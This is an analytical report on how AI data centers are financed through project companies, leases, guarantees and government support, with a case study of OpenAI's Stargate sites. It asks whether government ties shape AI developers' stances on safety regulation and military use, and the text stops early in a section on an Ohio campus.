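# How governments help finance AI data centers, and whether this shapes AI developers' positions on safety and military use

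## How AI data centers are financed and what governments contribute

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, along with the cooling and electrical equipment those chips need. The biggest new sites draw a gigawatt of electricity or more, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. AI developers (companies that train advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral) want many of these sites, but several cannot afford them. Private investors and lenders put up most of the money. Governments supply other things the projects need, such as land, power, permits and export approvals, and sometimes capital or guaranteed demand. Projects that combine private and government support in this way are called public–private arrangements.

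The governments that help finance AI data centers also write the rules on AI safety and buy AI for their armed forces. A developer that needs an energy department's goodwill to switch on its next data center might hesitate to oppose the same administration on a safety law or to refuse a military request. This concern may be overstated, because developers have many other reasons for the positions they take. Assessing it first requires knowing who pays for what and what a government could take away.

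### Why developers don't pay out of revenue

An AI data center with chips and servers installed costs between $21 million and $31 million per megawatt, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's overview of the market. A one-gigawatt site therefore costs at least $21 billion. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $17.5 billion on operations, which left no revenue for construction, as Nolan (2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on infrastructure and computing capacity. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised more than $100 billion by listing its shares in November, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI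 expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Together those sums cover a bit over a quarter of the commitments.

OpenAI is further from covering its own costs. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the company's finances, that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Its 2026 revenue was heading for about $35 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation in which the company needs about $856 billion of compute and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030. That averages $171 billion a year, nearly five times the 2026 revenue. OpenAI's forecast of its own cash shortfall over those years had fallen since May, from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though the compute bill had apparently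 grown. Both can be true because partners finance much of the build-out.

Financing is harder because construction bills come due years before a site earns anything. A developer could instead rent capacity on short terms, as Anthropic often did in 2026. But Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on short-term compute, which cost it far more than compute under multi-year deals. Developers therefore have a strong reason to commit to capacity early and for a long time.

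Google and Meta can draw on large advertising profits, but even companies like them have started to borrow. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes an industry-wide shift from operating cash to debt. Cleary Gottlieb cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $2.9 trillion in worldwide data center spending through 2028, of which $1.5 trillion would have to come from outside the big cloud companies' cash flow.

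### The project company and its lease

The standard solution is to set up a company whose only business is one project. Its sponsors put in equity, which is owners' money that is repaid last and absorbs losses first. The project company borrows the rest and builds the site. A tenant has usually signed a long lease before construction starts. Once the building is ready, the tenant's rent pays the lenders, and whatever remains goes to the owners. If the rent stops, lenders can seize the building, but they usually have only limited claims on the sponsors' other property. Sponsors like this protection, and lenders study the lease closely because of it.

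Blue Owl Capital, a firm that lends investors' money outside the banking system, owns 80% of the $27 billion Hyperion data center project in Louisiana, and Meta owns the other 20% (Fortune, 2025). Meta leases and operates the site. The rating agency S&P gave the project's bonds an A+, which reflects Meta's backing.

Deals like this often also include a joint venture, a company that several parties own and control together. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, a briefing by another law firm, describes a joint venture that owns all of the project company. The technology company takes a minority stake. It usually bears cost overruns and delays, and as tenant it often pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of rent. It can therefore own a fifth of a project while carrying most of the construction risk. In return, most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.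 BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing" because the tenant owes years of rent that work much like loan payments.

Accounting is only part of the attraction. Bayarte and Bhargava, in *Joint Ventures as the Operating System of AI Infrastructure*, looked at 100 AI infrastructure partnerships from 2021 to 2025 and found that half were joint ventures. Their explanation is that one partner has a power connection, another has capital, another knows how to run the machines, and an ordinary supply contract doesn't hold them together well enough. (Both work for a consultancy that advises on joint ventures, so some enthusiasm is to be expected.)

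Investors lend mostly against the data center's lease. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), written by lawyers who arrange these financings, describes the terms involved. A common lease runs 15 years, and lenders size the debt to that term because rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant may not take up. A right for the tenant to end the lease at will is "a non-starter". If the grid operator temporarily cuts the power, the tenant may get some rent back, up to a cap, but should not be able to end the lease. Good drafting can improve a bond's rating only up to a limit set by the tenant's own creditworthiness and the guarantee behind the rent.

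OpenAI has no rating from the major credit rating agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive, as Dina notes. A developer in that position needs to rely on another party's credit to borrow.

### What a guarantee is worth

A backstop is a promise by a financially stronger party to cover losses if the borrower or tenant fails to pay. It can lower the interest rate lenders charge. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. The owners put in 20%, and the project company borrows the other $8 billion. The tenant is a young AI company without a credit rating, so lenders charge 9% interest, or $720 million a year. If a guarantor with excellent credit promises to pay when the tenant doesn't, lenders accept 6%, or $480 million a year. The guarantee therefore saves the project company $240 million a year in interest without the guarantor having paid anything.

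That figure assumes the project owes the full $8 billion throughout. If the project company instead repays the loan in equal yearly installments over 15 years, the guarantee cuts each installment from about $990 million to about $820 million, saving around $2.5 billion in total. The guarantee also lets the project borrow more. If the rent leaves $820 million a year for lenders, the project can borrow $8 billion at 6% but only about $6.6 billion at 9%. Without the guarantee, the owners would need to find another $1.4 billion themselves or build a smaller data center.

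The guarantee moves the risk from the lenders to the guarantor. Suppose lenders estimate a 5% chance each year that the tenant fails, and expect to lose 60% of their money if it does. Their expected loss is 3% a year, or $240 million on $8 billion, which is the whole gap between the two interest rates. A government that guarantees the debt without charging a fee gives the project a benefit worth roughly $240 million a year, though it records no spending unless the tenant fails.

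Actual deals show gaps of similar size. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by a research group that tracks AI trends, analyzes a $34.5 billion financing for Anthropic. A dedicated company borrows the money, buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a chip company that profits as more of these systems go into service, agreed to cover shortfalls on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Most of the supported debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%. On the $24 billion, that difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year. As Epoch AI points out, this probably overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the supported lenders are also repaid before the others.

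Borrowing costs even more when the tenant has weak credit and no strong guarantor. *AI算力融资正被重新定价*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites a Bloomberg report on a $1.1 billion bond for a Virginia site that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, will lease for 15 years. Investors demanded a yield of 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points above the average for bonds with the same rating. S&P named the dependence on one speculative-grade tenant as a key risk.

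The terms of a backstop determine who bears which losses. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites behind Anthropic's expansion, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings. A cloud company called Fluidstack will rent them for ten years and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google will cover the rent if Fluidstack stops paying, but only once each building's lease has begun, so lenders depend on TeraWulf until then. Another type of backstop, the residual-value guarantee, pays the difference if an asset is re-leased or sold for less than a guaranteed value. Nvidia has given this type of guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus, capped at $105 billion and covering the buildings' value rather than OpenAI's rent (Dina, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, 2026). Some bonds also have lockboxes, where tenants pay rent into accounts that an independent trustee controls,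 so the money goes to the debt first (White & Case, *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*, 2026).

Guarantors expect something in return for their support. Google got rights to acquire TeraWulf shares for its support at Lake Mariner. It expected a stake of about 20% for backing Anthropic's leases at a Texas project, according to Quartz (2026). A government guarantor could also ask for shares, but unlike a private guarantor such as Broadcom, it could ask for things that never appear in a contract.

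Private backers can replace a state guarantee when capital is easy to raise, but when it is scarce, AI developers have more reason to want government support and to stay on good terms with whoever could offer it. Epoch AI judged in August 2026 that financing probably wouldn't be the immediate limit on growth, since investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Raising money became harder that autumn. Yields on CoreWeave bonds rose from 9.675% at their issue in June to about 15% in October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), which relays Reuters. By early December, OpenAI was still trying to close a scaled-back $20 billion funding round.

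### What governments put in

Money may not be a government's strongest card anyway. Cleary Gottlieb names power, not capital, as the main constraint on new data centers, and no private guarantor can issue an air permit. The main contributions are these:

- Land and permits: a government can offer public land, as the US Department of Energy has at its Portsmouth site in Ohio, and can approve or hold up construction.
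- Power: regulators and public utilities influence how soon a site gets its grid connection, which can take years.
- Loans and tax credits: a public lender can offer cheaper money than the market would, and many US states waive sales tax on servers.
- Shareholdings: a government can take a stake in a company, as the United States did with the chipmaker Intel.
- Sovereign-fund money: a state-owned investment fund, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX, can buy into a developer or a data center.
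- Export licenses: the United States requires permission to ship advanced AI chips to many countries, so a campus abroad may depend on Washington as well as on its host.
- Purchases: ministries, agencies and armed forces can sign contracts that give a developer steady revenue.

Forms of government support differ a lot in how well they would work as leverage over AI developers. Much of the support described in *Powering America's AI Future*, a public summary of the Department of Energy's data center work, goes to utilities and power plants. In February 2026 the department closed a $26.5 billion loan package with Georgia Power and Alabama Power for more than 16 gigawatts of generation. It also has $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades, and it has asked the federal energy regulator to consider reforms that would connect large users sooner. These measures benefit any data center in the region,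 whatever its tenant thinks about AI regulation, so it would be hard for an official to use them to punish one developer. An export license or a lease on a particular piece of federal land would be easier to use that way, because it is granted to a specific company.

A developer's exposure, meaning how much it stands to lose if a given government or investor withdraws support, depends more on the decisions still to be made than on the announced value of a deal. A lender that has paid out a loan can demand early repayment only if the contract allows it, but a government can still refuse a license for the next shipment of chips or a permit for the next phase of a data center campus.

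Federal, state and local governments don't always want the same thing from data centers. In July 2026, New York State began a pause of up to a year on environmental permits for the largest data centers, while the federal administration was urging companies to build faster. States also negotiate their own deals. Daniel Goetzel, in a post for the Harvard Kennedy School, describes a $72 million initiative in New Jersey with Microsoft, CoreWeave and Princeton. In his Virginia example, a fusion power plant, the state and county contributed only $2 million in incentives, but the state brought the local authorities and the main utility into the negotiations. He thinks the rush to secure sites and approvals gives states and towns real bargaining power. He may be right, but a developer with several candidate sites can make towns compete for its project, whereas it has no alternative to the one office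 that licenses chip exports.

Governments also make open demands. Under the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, technology companies that sign have to build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centers and pay for the new delivery lines. Wanting a grid connection is enough to explain why a company would sign, without assuming any hidden influence.

### Owning, partnering and endorsing

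Officials and companies call nearly all of these projects partnerships, whether a government owns part of the project or merely endorses it. A government that is a co-owner holds shares, either directly or through a fund or bank it controls. It has invested money that it can lose, and it has whatever votes the shareholders' agreement gives it. For example, the venture that Bayarte and Bhargava list between Abu Dhabi's MGX, Nvidia and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, includes state money from two countries. The US government, by contrast, only endorsed Stargate LLC. President Trump announced the venture at the White House in 2025, but its first equity funders were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, so the only state money in that group came from abroad. The announcement made the project look official, but it did not make the United States an owner or commit any American public money.

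At Portsmouth, the federal government's role is somewhere between landlord and shareholder. The Department of Energy says it is "partnering" there with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio, and the government is contributing federal land, but providing a site doesn't by itself give it an ownership stake.

These differ in who holds shares, who loses money if the project fails, and who can block a decision. The power to block decisions may not match the size of the stake. Bayarte and Bhargava warn that joint ventures often require every partner's consent for a list of "reserved matters", which can stall budgets and expansion. A state fund with a 10% stake and a veto over new financing might have more control than one with 40% and no veto.

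Owning a stake doesn't necessarily give a government leverage, though, because a state shareholder that hurts the venture also hurts its own investment. A government that has only endorsed a project loses no money by refusing it a permit, so endorsement alone could, in some circumstances, be more worrying than ownership.

### How a tie could change a position

A developer's policy position is what it says or does on a public question, including its testimony, its lobbying, the usage rules it sets for its models, and the contract terms it accepts. A financial tie might affect any of these in a few ways.

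People who worry that government support influences developers usually have in mind the fear of losing it. Officials don't need to make threats, because executives can work out for themselves that the people reviewing their application also see press coverage of the company. Lenders can add to this fear. Epoch AI notes that lenders have little evidence of how a company like Anthropic would fare through a change in regulation, and that they would ordinarily want a higher return for such uncertainty. If a public dispute with the government made them nervous, they could charge the developer more interest before any official acted. On the hypothetical $8 billion loan, each percentage point added before signing would cost $80 million a year.

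Hope of gaining support works differently because it affects companies that have no deal yet. A developer still seeking a ministry's support might be more careful about what it says than one that already has its loan. This makes influence hard to measure, because a comparison of developers with and without government ties could show no difference even if both groups were self-censoring.

Some of what looks like developers' deference to the government is shared interest. In its summary, the Department of Energy calls American AI dominance "essential" and wants data centers built quickly. A developer that wants to build quickly will sincerely agree with much of that, and would have agreed even without access to federal land.

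Access to officials is the subtlest thing governments contribute. Negotiating over a site or a power line takes months of meetings, and people who meet that frequently come to see problems in similar terms. Executives and officials may each soften a position because they understand, or think they understand, the other side's reasons.

The causation could also run the other way, because governments may choose partners that already agree with them. If an administration dislikes safety regulation and gives its best sites to developers who also dislike it, developers with government ties will share the administration's views without having been influenced by those ties. Checking whether a company's views changed before or after a deal helps distinguish the two explanations, but only partly, since a company that wants a deal can adjust its views a year before signing.

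### Regulatory capture and sunk investment

Economists have studied for decades how companies and governments influence each other, mostly in other industries. The literature on regulatory capture is about companies influencing the state. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this line to the technology sector. Stigler reasoned that an industry will spend money and effort to get a favorable rule because it gains a lot from one, while the cost is spread across millions of people who each lose a few dollars and have no reason to study the matter. The industry can also offer politicians the votes and resources they need.

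In a model of capture that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published in 1991, the regulator learns something about a firm that the legislature doesn't know, and the firm rewards the regulator for keeping quiet. Capture in this model depends on hidden information, and the more a firm gains from secrecy, the more it will pay for it. The model fits AI well. *Law Proofing the Future* identifies fast innovation, concentrated resources and an information gap between companies and regulators as conditions that favor capture. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field includes a broad definition on which special interests can capture any kind of state intervention, which would cover a power subsidy or a land grant as much as a safety rule. Capture doesn't require bribery either, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process "need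 not be a corrupt one".

According to capture theory, companies can influence the governments that regulate them. So when a developer and a government with financial ties both favor a light-touch safety law, either may have persuaded the other, and the financial ties don't show which.

The second body of theory explains how a government could gain power over a company after the company has invested. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian illustrated the basic problem in 1978 with a printing press, which its owner leases to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a discount of nearly $2,000 a day, and the owner will accept because leasing to the other customer would bring in even less. Economists call this hold-up. Companies usually guard against it with long contracts or by putting the two businesses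 under common ownership.

Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern between companies and governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A country that wants a mine has to offer generous terms to attract a foreign company. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move its investment elsewhere, so the government pushes for a better deal. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

A data center is less tied to its site than a mine because its owner can move the chips, up to a point. The buildings and electrical systems, which make up 30% to 50% of the cost according to Cleary Gottlieb, stay in place. An AI developer may own none of this, but its money is still legally committed if it has signed a 15-year lease that it cannot terminate. If a site is worth $10 billion with its power connection and export licenses, and $4 billion to the next-best user without them, up to $6 billion depends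 on officials' continued cooperation. Under the theory, a government's bargaining power should be greatest when the developer has committed its money but still needs approvals, so a campus built in phases would be more exposed than one that received every approval at the start.

The risk of hold-up, where a government demands new concessions once a developer has built, may be limited. A government that does this to one developer deters others. It may also have its own stake in the project, such as loans to a utility that built power plants for that developer, or jobs it promised voters. Developers can also spread their projects across sites and builders, as Anthropic's expansion through Fluidstack does with five sites and several builders. The risk therefore depends on the facts of each deal, and in some deals the government may be the side that can't withdraw.

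### Four questions for judging influence

Hardly anyone writes down that a company changed its view on a safety bill to protect a power contract, so the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Four questions help in weighing it.

1. Did the position change after the tie began? If a developer held the same view for years before the deal, the deal didn't create it. The difficulty is dating the tie. Talks start long before an announcement, so a change that comes six months before the signing could still be a result of it.

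2. Did developers without the tie change too? If they all moved in the same direction at the same time, something common to all of them, such as an election or a new rival, is the likelier cause. Few large developers are free of government ties altogether, so in practice this means comparing companies with more exposure to companies with less. Hope of a future deal muddies even that.

3. Did the developer ever act against its backer at a cost? Criticism that costs nothing proves little. A company that gives up a contract, or sues the government that licenses its exports, has shown that the tie did not decide the matter, at least on that occasion. The opposite inference is weaker: a company that never defied its backer may simply never have disagreed with it.

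4. Is there direct evidence, such as internal documents, testimony under oath or court findings? This counts for far more than the other three, and it is rare. Data center contracts have often carried strict confidentiality clauses, and companies seldom publish their dealings with officials unless a lawsuit or an investigation forces them to. A lack of documents therefore says little either way, particularly for deals signed in the past year or two.

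## Stargate in the United States

On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump announced at the White House that a new company called Stargate would spend $500 billion on AI data centers in the United States. Three executives joined him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing. Son also mentioned a fourth partner, Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund MGX.

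Stargate is a private venture. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised on financing its first site, mistakenly called it "an estimated $500 billion federal government initiative" in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). Companies other than the venture itself own most of the data centers that now carry its name.

### How the deal reached the White House

OpenAI and Microsoft had used the name Stargate in 2024 for a supercomputer that would cost about $100 billion. But Microsoft decided not to lease the first large site, in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI found other partners. Under a new agreement, Microsoft got the first chance to supply any further computing OpenAI needed, and OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined.

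In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which SoftBank co-signed, the partners said they would invest $500 billion over four years in infrastructure for OpenAI and start deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman.

At the White House, the executives gave Trump much of the credit. According to the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Son said he had promised Trump a $100 billion investment in December, Trump had told him to make it $200 billion, and he was now returning with $500 billion. "We wouldn't have decided unless you won," Son added. Altman and Ellison both said they couldn't do it without Trump. The partners had signed the agreement the day before these remarks, on Inauguration Day.

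Some of this was flattery. Ellison told the same audience that the first data centers were already under construction. Crusoe (2025), the company building them, says work began in June 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The Washington Post reported that week that the companies had been working on the deal for months before the election. Trump's victory may well have affected the size of the promise and the date of the announcement, but the Abilene campus was already being built before he won.

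### The dispute over the money

The Information reported two days later that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion and own 40% of the venture, while Oracle and MGX would each put in about $7 billion. Those contributions total $52 billion, roughly half of what the partners had promised to deploy immediately. The rest would come from loans and from limited partners, outside investors who don't run the business. MGX's $7 billion, the only state money in the plan, was about 13% of the equity and 1.4% of the $500 billion.

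Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI and was then advising Trump, said SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the site. In *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) partly agreed with both men. They wrote that SoftBank didn't have nearly enough money, but that construction in Texas was under way. They considered only the first phase certain, and it made up only part of the initial $100 billion.

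News reports over the next few months supported the skeptics, at least about the joint venture. In March 2025 Oracle still hadn't signed a Stargate contract, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. In June its chief executive, Safra Catz, told analysts that Stargate "is still in formation", according to CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings*. Bloomberg reported in August that the project had not started and had raised none of the money for its $500 billion budget, and attributed the delay to market uncertainty, the valuation of AI hardware and American trade policy. The administration that had endorsed the venture may therefore also have been slowing it down through its trade policy. It is also unclear how much MGX ever paid in of its $7 billion.

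Altman was right about the building site, though. Other companies were paying for it.

### Who paid for Abilene

Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and the campus's electrical infrastructure. The City of Abilene annexed more than 800 acres for the campus in 2021, and the city and Taylor County approved tax abatements for Lancium that December, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*. Lancium leases part of the land to Crusoe, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the local body that recruits employers, said when it announced the expansion to eight buildings. Lancium closed its own $600 million debt package in October 2025, according to Wilson (2025) in *Lancium Secures $600MM Debt Financing to Advance Clean Campus Development*.

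A joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and an investment firm called Primary Digital Infrastructure owns the eight buildings and raised $15 billion to construct them. In *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler uses reports in the Financial Times and The Information to trace that money. JPMorgan provided most of the debt in two loans totaling $9.6 billion, and Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion of cash, so lenders covered about two-thirds of the construction cost. They could count on a single long lease for the entire campus, which Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) mentions alongside the loans.

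Oracle holds that lease, for 15 years. It also planned to buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips for the site at a cost of around $40 billion, and to rent the computing power to OpenAI. (Estimates of the total vary a lot. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the finished campus at $31.2 billion.)

OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the owners of the buildings, and the owners repay JPMorgan and pay Lancium for the land. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent and would be left with chips that lose value much faster than buildings do. JPMorgan would risk losses only if Oracle failed as well. Oracle's lease therefore lets the owners borrow without a separate guarantee, even though OpenAI has no credit rating.

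Oracle now depends heavily on OpenAI. When the two companies' $300 billion computing contract became public, SiliconANGLE (2025) observed that Oracle was betting much of its future revenue on one customer. The contract equals nearly half of the $638 billion in signed but unearned revenue that Oracle reported for the end of its 2026 fiscal year.

Stargate LLC, the company Trump announced, isn't part of this chain, and neither are the federal government and MGX. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Stargate LLC "has not invested in the site". A city and a county gave the public support to the landowner more than three years before the White House event. If the federal government had fallen out with OpenAI in 2025, it would have had no loan to call in or lease to end at Abilene.

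Construction has gone fairly well. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were operating by November 1. The campus can now supply its computers with about 824 megawatts. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model there.

OpenAI and Oracle had also planned to use an extension next door, but dropped the idea in March 2026. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they had struggled to agree on financing and that OpenAI's needs had changed. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* records that Microsoft took the site instead. When another company will readily take a site, the developer and the local authorities have little leverage over each other, because the developer can leave before it has committed much and the authorities still get their data center.

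### Borrowing for the other sites

Oracle and its partners then used similar financing to raise larger sums elsewhere. Banks including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs arranged $38 billion for two campuses that the developer Vantage is building in Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin. According to the financial site Parameter, the borrower pays only interest during construction and begins repaying the loan itself once the sites are operating. That suits a project with no rent coming in, but the lenders are still owed the full amount when the sites open.

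The campus in Saline Township, Michigan, was harder to finance. Oracle closed a $16.3 billion package for it, and the bond investor PIMCO took roughly $10 billion after American banks pulled back over doubts about future demand for AI infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund*. Oracle had assembled $72 billion of debt through its data center partners, across Michigan, Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico, according to the same article. Oracle's credit rating was near the bottom of investment grade, with a negative outlook. The president's endorsement evidently did little to settle the banks' doubts about Oracle's finances and about whether people would pay for AI.

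Oracle is taking on debt of its own in addition to its partners' debt. Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) describes a plan to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026 by selling bonds and shares. TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* reports that Oracle spent $23.7 billion more than its operations brought in during the fiscal year that ended that spring, and that it expected to raise about $40 billion more the following fiscal year. Some customers also supply their own hardware, which reduces what Oracle has to borrow. The Russian news site ServerNews reports in *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) that Oracle said in November 2026 it had secured all the financing for its current round of investment, including money from its suppliers.

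All of these lenders and investors are private. If the bet on OpenAI fails, the losses fall first on the shareholders of Oracle and its partners, and then on banks and bondholders. American taxpayers have not guaranteed any of this debt. A failure on this scale might still create pressure for a government rescue, but any rescue would be a political choice made at the time.

### From a joint venture to a label

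Within months, OpenAI was using the name Stargate for projects outside the joint venture. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* noted in 2025 that Oracle and OpenAI were apparently building without SoftBank, though Altman called the data centers "Stargate Sites". That September, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites under the name, and one in Michigan followed. By April 2026, the United States had seven Stargate sites with a total planned capacity of more than nine gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Oracle was to own the computing hardware at five of them and SoftBank at the other two, so Stargate LLC would own none of the hardware.

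Meanwhile the joint venture had stalled. The Information reported in February 2026 that it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had been arguing over their responsibilities since the previous summer. OpenAI and SoftBank both wanted control of one Texas site. At a long meeting in Tokyo, they agreed that SoftBank would own and develop the site, while OpenAI would control the design and take a long lease, according to Tom's Hardware. Chen writes in *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives* that OpenAI also turned to cloud companies to cover its shortage of computing power.

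OpenAI has since redefined the term. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, calls Stargate the company's "long-term effort" to build computing capacity and says that financing models and partnership structures "may evolve". It also says that OpenAI had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. "Securing" must mean sites and contracts, because only about 0.6 gigawatts was running at the time, all of it in Abilene.

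The Stargate label now covers projects with very different owners and backers, including a campus in the United Arab Emirates and one in Argentina that had not progressed beyond a letter of intent as of May 2026. OpenAI's largest American commitment is a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio that it is leasing from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

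As of late 2026, Stargate consists of a working campus in Abilene, six other American sites announced in 2025, and a growing number of later deals. Most of the six sites are due for completion in 2028. The joint venture that was supposed to own the infrastructure has no known data centers. Stargate's dependence on the government has to be assessed site by site, since little can be inferred about Ohio or Abu Dhabi from Abilene.

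### What the federal government contributed

Trump offered the executives help with electricity, saying he would "help a lot through emergency declarations" and let them build power plants next to their data centers. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before, and Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI* (2025) describes how he linked his energy orders to AI. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, pointed out that he gave no details of how the companies would get their power. In July 2025, he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers.

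This help could be valuable because at least three of the seven sites that Epoch AI reviewed will burn gas in their own power plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection. But state agencies issue most of the air permits these plants need, so the federal government controls only part of the process.

The January announcement came with no federal money, and OpenAI's competitors could also use the energy and permitting orders, so these measures gave the administration little leverage over OpenAI in particular. The administration could perhaps have delayed an individual federal permit, but it had that power before Stargate and has it over any developer that needs a permit.

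### What each side gained

The Washington Examiner's *Trump courts AI and defends pardons* described Trump as looking for quick wins in the first days of his term. Stargate gave him one at almost no cost to the government. He called it a "resounding declaration of confidence in America's potential under a new President" and counted it among nearly $3 trillion of new investment he said he had secured. Three well-known executives also publicly credited him for the project, although its first buildings predated his election.

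OpenAI got publicity from the president's involvement. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) described it as "taking full advantage of the current political publicity frenzy". The attention probably helped it find sites. By September the partners had reviewed over 300 proposals from more than 30 states, according to SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate*. A company offering to spend $500 billion would have attracted many proposals without the president's involvement, so it is hard to say how much the White House added. Altman also gained a friendly public relationship with a president whose advisers included Musk, one of Altman's main rivals. That relationship may have been worth more to OpenAI than any of the energy orders, and a company could lose that kind of benefit by criticizing the administration.

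The partners' announcement doesn't commit them to a position on AI regulation or military use. It says the project will provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies", but attaches no terms to that. In their speeches, the executives talked about investment, jobs and curing cancer. The companies and the administration may have a private understanding, which would be unlikely to appear in a press release. Still, OpenAI had its own reasons to want light regulation, so the administration didn't need to offer anything in return for its agreement on that.

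Almost two years later, pressure from voters led to the clearest case of OpenAI adjusting a policy position to protect its data centers. On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit or scale back AI infrastructure. Two days later, OpenAI published promises to the communities where it builds (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). It said it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, apart from narrow protections for things like trade secrets. It also promised to draw less power when the grid was under strain, and to provide financial assurances to protect other electricity customers if it delayed or canceled a project. OpenAI asked lawmakers to make some of these practices compulsory.

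The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the election, although it had already promised in January to pay for its own electricity and grid upgrades. Google made a similar promise about a Wyoming data center on the same day, and Anthropic had done so in February. The whole industry faced the same angry voters, so OpenAI's ties to any one government aren't needed to explain the change. The concessions were also about electricity bills and secrecy, which matter directly to people living near a data center. We can't infer from them whether OpenAI would compromise on safety rules or military contracts if a federal agency controlled the permits.

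## The PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio

The federal government has far more say over OpenAI's largest planned campus than it had over the one in Abilene. The site is in Pike County, Ohio, around a former uranium plant. The Department of Energy controls some of the land, work on much of the rest needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the Department of Commerce is arranging for Japan to pay for about $33 billion of gas power plants.

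At full size, the PORTS-Pike campus would draw about 10 gigawatts of electricity, with about 8 going to the computers and the rest to cooling and other equipment. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is the developer, OpenAI is the tenant, and the chipmaker Nvidia has promised to cover certain losses if OpenAI stops paying.

### Federal land and permits

The Atomic Energy Commission chose the site for a uranium plant in 1952 because of its power and water, as the market newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) recounts in *Route 23, Ohio*. The plant has since closed, which left spare capacity on the transmission lines.

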